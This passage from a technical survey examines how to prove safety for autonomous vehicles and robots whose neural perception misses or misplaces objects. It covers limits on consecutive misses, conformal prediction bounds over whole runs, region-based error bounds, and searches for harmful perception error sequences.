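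From any remaining cell, the system stays in the safe region for *K* periods and ends in a remaining cell, so it stays safe forever. The proof is conservative because it resets the miss count at the start of each block of *K* periods. If the limit is two misses in any five consecutive periods, for example, the proof also covers two misses at the end of one block followed by two at the start of the next, which the limit forbids.

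*SAW* verified all six test systems in 5 to 751 seconds, with limits on misses ranging from one in five to two in 100. An earlier method by the same group verified none of them. But the systems had only one or two variables, and the grid had to be fine enough, as one system passed with 100 divisions per variable but not with 15. A grid with 50 divisions per variable has 2,500 cells for two variables and 15.6 billion for six, so this approach is unlikely to work directly for a detailed vehicle model.

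### Losses that hide part of the state

A limit on consecutive misses can prevent long gaps and still leave the controller without information it needs. Jungers, Kundu and Heemels (2016), in *Observability and controllability analysis of linear systems subject to data losses*, give an example that amounts to a sensor measuring two quantities in turn. If every second measurement is lost, the controller receives only one of the quantities, and the other remains unknown however long the system runs.

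Limits of one and three consecutive losses both allow this pattern. If at least three of every four measurements arrive, two consecutive measurements will always arrive at some point, and together they determine both quantities.

Jungers and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether an automaton allows such a harmful pattern. If any allowed sequence hides part of the state, a repeating one does too. The program tests longer and longer repeating patterns and, at the same time, checks whether all allowed sequences of a given length reveal the whole state. One of the two searches always ends. They also give an algorithm that determines whether the controller can still steer the system to any desired state when control inputs are lost.

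These results assume that the measurements that arrive are exact. With a noisy camera, a pattern that reveals the state in principle might still do so too slowly to be useful.

### Late computations and missed objects

A computer can tell when a calculation is late, so it can respond by holding the last control input, using the late result when it arrives, or giving the next calculation a higher priority. Moyano and colleagues designed a scheduler that raises the priority. To meet a limit of eight missed deadlines in 20, it enforces the stricter limit of one in three by giving the two calculations after each miss the task's highest priority. Only about 1% of the sequences that satisfy the limit of eight in 20 also satisfy one in three, but the stricter limit is much easier to guarantee.

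A missed object gives no such signal, so the controller receives the same input as it would on an empty road. A proof can still cover this case if it correctly models what the controller does after a miss. In the braking example, the car holds its speed until the first detection. If it instead accelerated at 2 m/s² whenever the road appeared empty, six consecutive misses would leave it 27.6 m in which to stop, but it would need 28.1 m. The limit would therefore fall from seven consecutive misses to five.

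A wrong position is harder to handle than a missed detection because it looks like a valid measurement. If a controller starts braking when the reported distance falls to 25 m, and the detector places the obstacle 5 m too far away in every frame, the car starts braking at 20 m and can crash even though the detector never missed the obstacle. An engineer could count frames with an error above some threshold, such as 1 m, as misses. The proof would then have to cover any action the controller might take in response to such an error, as well as errors of up to 1 m in the remaining frames.

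The safety case template by Salay and colleagues can express limits of this kind. It describes hazardous misperception patterns, which are sequences of errors that cause a crash in a given scenario. One example they give of an error pattern is a drive in which at least 30% of frames contain a missed object within 20 m. In the scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, where 14 consecutive misses lead to a crash, the corresponding limit is 13. Salay and colleagues estimate how likely a detector is to exceed such a limit, rather than assuming it never will.

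### How often a detector breaks the limit

An estimate is all that is available, because no scheduler can force a detector to find the obstacle after seven misses. Suppose a car follows another for an hour at ten frames a second, and misses follow a two-state chain with miss rate *p* and persistence *q*. Over *n* frames, the expected number of bursts longer than *N* misses, and the approximate chance of at least one, are

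```
expected number     E = n · p · (1 − q) · q^N
chance              1 − e^(−E)
```

Here n · p · (1 − q) is the expected number of bursts, and q^N is the probability that a burst lasts longer than *N* frames. For a limit of seven, a miss rate of 10% and 36,000 frames, this gives:

| Persistence | Expected violations per hour | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
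| 20% | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 42% |
| 40% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 80% | 151 | almost 100% |

If misses were independent, the limit would hold for about 3,000 hours on average. At a persistence of 80%, it would be violated every 24 seconds on average. Keeping the chance of a violation below 1% per hour at that persistence would require a limit of 51 consecutive misses, which last 5.1 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 102 m in that time.

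The proof is still useful when the limit sometimes fails. If the vehicle is safe whenever the limit holds, then

```
P(crash) ≤ P(the misses break the limit)
```

Engineers can estimate the right-hand side by counting whole runs, provided that the runs are independent and their controller and conditions match those of the later driving. To show with 95% confidence that violations occur less than once per 10,000 hours, they would need about 30,000 hours without a violation. A looser limit is easier to support with data, but the proof must then cover more sequences.

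### Use in neural perception

Most recent work on weakly-hard constraints still concerns deadlines. For example, *REPOSE* (2026) studies the overhead of adding security operations to real-time systems, and finds it substantially lower when a program may miss a limited number of deadlines, such as two in 20, than when it may miss none. Applications to neural perception seem to be rare.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a restricted area. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in camera images, and the software confirms a sign if enough of 12 consecutive images contain a detection, in any order. This rule is similar to a limit on consecutive misses, but it limits the total number of misses within a window.

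The window is short because the system must detect the sign from no more than 85 m away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 m during the pilot's assumed three-second reaction time and needs another 20 m to brake. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.

Pai derives requirements for the network from a permitted failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the perception component. These include how many of the 12 images the network may miss the sign in and how likely it may be to miss the sign in a single image. The permitted miss probability per image depends heavily on how misses cluster. If three detections are enough to confirm a sign, it is about 30% when misses are independent across images, but only 0.02% when the network either detects a given sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12.

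## Bounds over whole runs and worst-case error sequences

A limit on misses restricts how often a detector fails. If perception returns a number, such as the distance to the car ahead or the offset from the lane centre, an engineer can limit the size of the error instead.

### Errors confined to a set

The simplest analysis assumes the error stays within a fixed range, such as −10 to 10 cm, in every frame. A reachability program then calculates, step by step, every state the vehicle could reach with errors in that range. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for every sequence of errors within the range, however strongly the errors depend on one another.

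The lane-keeping car from an earlier section removes 30% of its estimated offset in each frame. With errors of up to 10 cm, it stays within 10 cm of the centre, and a constant error of 10 cm takes it to that limit. If the errors are spread evenly over the range and independent in each frame, the offset has a standard deviation of only 2.4 cm. The worst-case limit is therefore exact for the most persistent errors but very loose for independent ones. The computed limit is often looser still, because the program describes the reachable states with simple shapes that also contain unreachable ones, and this excess builds up over time.

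If a detector's output is either a hit or a miss, the set of possible outputs contains both, so the worst case is a miss in every frame. The approach is then useless without a limit on the number of misses.

A single error outside the range invalidates the proof. A 2 m error in one frame would move the lane-keeping car by 60 cm. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that a worst-case bound on a network's error may be impossible to obtain without strong and often unrealistic assumptions. They instead use a bound that holds for an entire run with a stated probability.

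### Conformal prediction on whole runs

Conformal prediction derives such a bound from recorded runs. Each of *N* calibration runs receives a score, which is the largest error that occurred in it:

```
score of run j     s_j = largest error in run j
bound              η   = k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉
guarantee          P(all errors in a new run are at most η) ≥ 1 − α
```

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest score. A new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

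This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs with the same controller in the same mix of conditions are exchangeable. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), like other work of this kind, treats the complete error sequence of a run as one sample, so the frames within a run can depend on one another in any way.

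A bound that holds for 99% of individual frames may hold throughout far fewer than 99% of runs. Over 100 frames, the probability that at least one error exceeds the bound could be as high as 100 × 1%, or 100%. If the errors are independent, the bound holds throughout a run of that length with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table compares two extremes for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, for which the 99% frame-level bound is 2.58 m.

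| Errors within a run of 100 frames | Runs in which the frame-level bound always holds | 95% bound for whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 3.47 m |
| Constant | 99% | 1.96 m |

An engineer can also obtain a whole-run guarantee by making each frame's bound stricter. For a 95% guarantee over 100 frames, each bound must hold with 99.95% probability, which gives 3.48 m in both rows. This bound is barely larger than necessary if the errors are independent, but far too cautious if they persist. It also requires at least 1,999 calibration runs, because with fewer the formula for *k* gives a position beyond the largest recorded score. The whole-run method needs only 19 runs for 95%.

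Stricter guarantees require many more runs with either method. A whole-run probability of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 runs, and a safety case for a car would need far more. The guarantee also covers only runs of the same length as those sampled. An hour of driving contains 360 ten-second runs, and a 95% bound allows each up to a 5% chance of failure.

The probability is an average over all runs, as *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* notes, and not a guarantee for each state or condition. If 10% of runs take place in glare, a 95% bound can fail in half of the glare runs and still be valid.

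### Separate bounds for each region

A single bound has to be large enough for the places where perception is worst. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each. A run's score in a region is its largest error while the vehicle was there. If α_i is the permitted probability that an error exceeds the bound in region *i*, the probability of a failure anywhere is at most

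```
α_1 + α_2 + … + α_M
```

If an allowed failure probability of 5% is split equally among seven regions, each region's bound must hold with a probability of 99.3%. Using more regions describes the errors more accurately but leaves each region a smaller share of the 5%.

They tested this on a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first roll back to gain speed. A neural network estimates the car's position from images, which they blurred to make the task harder. Of 4,000 runs with 90 steps each, they used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Choosing the regions on separate runs keeps the runs used for the bounds exchangeable with new ones. A reachability program then allowed any error within the bounds at every step.

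The position can range from −1.2 to 0.6, a width of 1.8. The table shows the width of the set of positions the car could have reached at the step where that set is widest.

| Error bound | Largest width |
|---|---|
| One bound for all positions | 0.939 |
| A separate bound for each time step | 0.225 |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |
| Seven regions chosen by an optimisation program | 0.115 |

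With one bound for all positions, the possible positions cover more than half the track at some point, so the analysis proves very little. Using a separate bound for each region makes a large difference here because the blur affects some positions much more than others.

Geng, Waite and colleagues extended the method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Splitting the error budget unequally reduced the total size of the reachable sets by less than 4%. Using more data to tune the bounds for each time step reduced the largest width with those bounds to 0.177. The best result with regions stayed at 0.114 but took 283 hours to compute instead of 48, because the program must follow each case separately whenever the possible positions span two regions.

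Their second test was a simulated model racing car that takes a corner using lidar. With region-based bounds, they proved that the car stays at least 21.1 cm from the walls, compared with 20.0 cm with time-based bounds. The total reachable area was practically the same for both. So the benefit depends on how much the errors vary with the state and how much of that variation time-based bounds already capture.

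The bounds held in 94.7% to 96.1% of the test runs for the hill-climbing car and in 96.6% to 97.7% for the racing car. The values slightly below 95% are within expected sampling error.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies regional bounds to robots that follow one another by camera. A single bound was either too large when the leader was easy to see or too small near the edge of the camera's view. Margins that grew near the edge led to more safe runs in simulation.

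### When the controller changes

Both studies of regional bounds recorded their runs with the same controller they analysed. Replacing the controller changes which states the vehicle visits, so the old runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. Waite and colleagues leave the use of data from a different controller to future work.

Using the bound as a safety margin also changes the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the resulting circular dependency, in which the new controller produces different data and recalibrating on that data changes the controller again.

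A limit on how much the distribution changes can preserve part of the guarantee. If the new controller makes no set of runs more than three times as likely as before, a bound that failed in at most 5% of the old runs fails in at most 15% of the new ones. But such factors grow quickly with the length of a run. A factor of 1.05 per step can compound to 131 over 100 steps, which leaves no guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that these corrections have seen limited practical use because such quantities are difficult to evaluate, particularly when there are many variables. The engineer can avoid the problem by recording new runs with the new controller, provided the controller then stays unchanged.

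### Reserving risk for persistent failures

In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee safety over a whole run when a robot's detections are correlated. Their system, CORE, uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, to identify areas the robot should avoid, such as the floor around a "wet floor" sign. They recognise that if the model misses such an area once, it will probably miss it again.

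They handle this in two steps. They first set aside a share γ of the total permitted risk δ for contexts in which the model persistently fails. For all other contexts, they assume a detection probability *m* that is lower than the measured one, and calculate the probability of missing an area in *k* observations as

```
(1 − m)^k
```

The proof tracks a quantity that grows as the robot approaches the nearest undetected unsafe area. The robot collects enough observations to keep this quantity low on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches the value corresponding to entry into the area is then at most δ − γ. Adding γ for the bad contexts gives δ.

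The proof takes *m* and γ as given. The multiplication is valid only if the model detects the area with a probability of at least *m* even after several misses. Ravichandran and colleagues assume this without proving it. A lower average detection probability does not ensure it, just as a confidence interval around a 10% miss rate does not contain a persistence of 80%.

Their result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. In a test on 100 images, the model identified unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time, and they used a lower confidence limit of 75%. A 99% confidence limit for 100 images requires about that much reduction, so the lower figure leaves little or no allowance for correlation. The robot can make three observations while it covers 4 m, and if misses are independent, the probability of three misses is 0.25³, or 1.6%. From this error model, they derive a guarantee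 that at least 90% of runs are safe.

The main text assigns a third of the permitted risk to γ, but the calculation in the appendix sets γ to zero, an assumption described there as "not conservative". The appendix also gives a fallback in which the model always fails in 25% of contexts and works almost perfectly in the rest, which lowers the guarantee from 90% to 75%.

Suppose the model always misses the unsafe area in 12% of contexts and misses it in 3.4% of images from the other contexts. Its average detection rate is still 85%, but at least 12% of runs end in an unsafe area, more than the guarantee allows. Reserving a third of the 10% would not cover this either. Testing on single images cannot rule out this case, because it doesn't show whether the model fails repeatedly in the same place.

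CORE prevented 28 of 30 attempts (93%) to steer the robot into an unsafe area in simulation, and 13 of 15 (87%) on a real robot. Even if the simulated runs are treated as independent, their result is compatible with a true rate between 79% and 98%. They may not be independent, because they were five repetitions of each of six tasks. The experiments therefore support the system's usefulness but can't confirm the 90% guarantee.

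### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues' correction method uses the set of true states that could have produced the current estimate. If the estimated distance to the car ahead is 30 m and the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 34 m, the controller acts as if the true distance were 22 m. The method made 33 of 45 unsafe runs safe.

The corrected vehicle provably stays safe if two conditions hold at every step: the set contains the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The proof proceeds one step at a time and assumes nothing about how the errors are related, so it also covers persistent errors.

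The second condition is plausible for distance, since braking for a near car is also safe if the car is further away. It is doubtful for lane position, because if the set contains states near both edges, steering away from the left edge takes a car near the right edge out of its lane.

The first condition often failed on new data, where the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. If such failures were independent, only one in 10,000 runs of 100 frames would avoid them entirely. The 33 successful runs suggest that the failures cluster in certain runs or that brief failures often do no harm.

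Miao and colleagues expect any method that learns the sets from data to have this problem. Conformal prediction would limit it. Each run's score would be the largest distance between the true state and the set during that run, and widening every set by a high quantile of these scores would keep the true state inside the sets throughout most runs. The wider sets would make the controller act more cautiously, so the calibration runs would have to include the widening.

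### Searching for harmful error sequences

Engineers can also look for crashes directly, by letting a program choose the perception errors in a simulation. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, did this for a car that follows another at 70 km/h and must brake when the lead car stops. They trained an error model on the YOLOv3 detector's results on real images. The model uses 14 values, including an object's type, position and degree of occlusion, to calculate the probability that the detector finds the object.

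Their program ran ten rounds of 100 simulations. After each round, it selected the most dangerous runs and adjusted the detection probabilities to make similar runs more common. It learned to leave detection almost unchanged at safe distances and to lower it where a miss could cause a crash. To correct for this, each crash counts in proportion to its true likelihood:

```
crash probability ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(run) / q(run)     over the runs that crash
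```

Here *p* is the probability of the run's errors under the error model, *q* is their probability under the adjusted model, and *N* is the number of final simulations.

| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Error model without adjustment | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection probability of 50% everywhere | 77 of 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Adaptive sampling | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

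The second method caused the most crashes, but its estimate was useless because it also produced misses at distances where they made no difference, and runs with those extra misses are extremely unlikely.

The accuracy of the 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ estimate depends on the error model, which multiplies the probabilities for single frames. In the braking example, suppose a search raises the miss probability from 10% to 50%. Eight misses in a row then occur in one run in 256. With independent misses, each such run has a weight of 0.2⁸, and the estimate is one in 100 million. With a persistence of 80%, the correct weight is 5.4 and the estimate is 2.1%. The search finds the same crash in both cases, but an error model without persistence underestimates its probability by a factor of two million. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their 14 values probably omit important influences, such as weather and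 time of day.

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) searches for errors that cause a collision even though perception scores well on standard measures. The researchers first tuned a driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random simulations of each of five traffic scenarios. Their search then removed one vehicle from the perceived scene and shortened the gap in its detections as far as possible while still causing a collision. Finally, it restored more detections at random and added small position errors, keeping only changes that raised the perception score and still led to a collision.

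The search found collisions in all five scenarios. One collision, during a left turn, required a single missed detection out of 390, with position errors averaging 6 cm. Causing a collision while following a vehicle in the same lane took at least 63 missed detections. Most of the error sequences scored better than 99% of the detector's results on real data.

In some of the harmful sequences, the position errors shifted gradually from frame to frame and misled the tracker. Independent random errors would rarely form such a pattern, which may help explain why the random simulations found no collisions. The harmful sequences were not unusual under the error model, but this doesn't establish the crash rate, which depends on the total probability of all harmful sequences. Sadeghi and colleagues say that total can't be computed in practice.

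If 100 random simulations produce no collision, the collision probability under the error model is below 3% with 95% confidence. A targeted search that finds no collision doesn't provide this bound, because it doesn't draw errors at their natural frequency. It can't test every sequence either, since 100 frames allow about 10³⁰ sequences of hits and misses. Harmful sequences can also be isolated, so a search could come close to one and miss it. When Sadeghi and colleagues randomly changed the harmful sequences they had found, the share that still caused a collision fell quickly as the changes grew.

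A search also can't find errors it isn't designed to produce. Both programs could hide real vehicles, and the one by Sadeghi and colleagues could also move them, but neither could add a vehicle that doesn't exist, so they couldn't have found a crash caused by braking for a false object.
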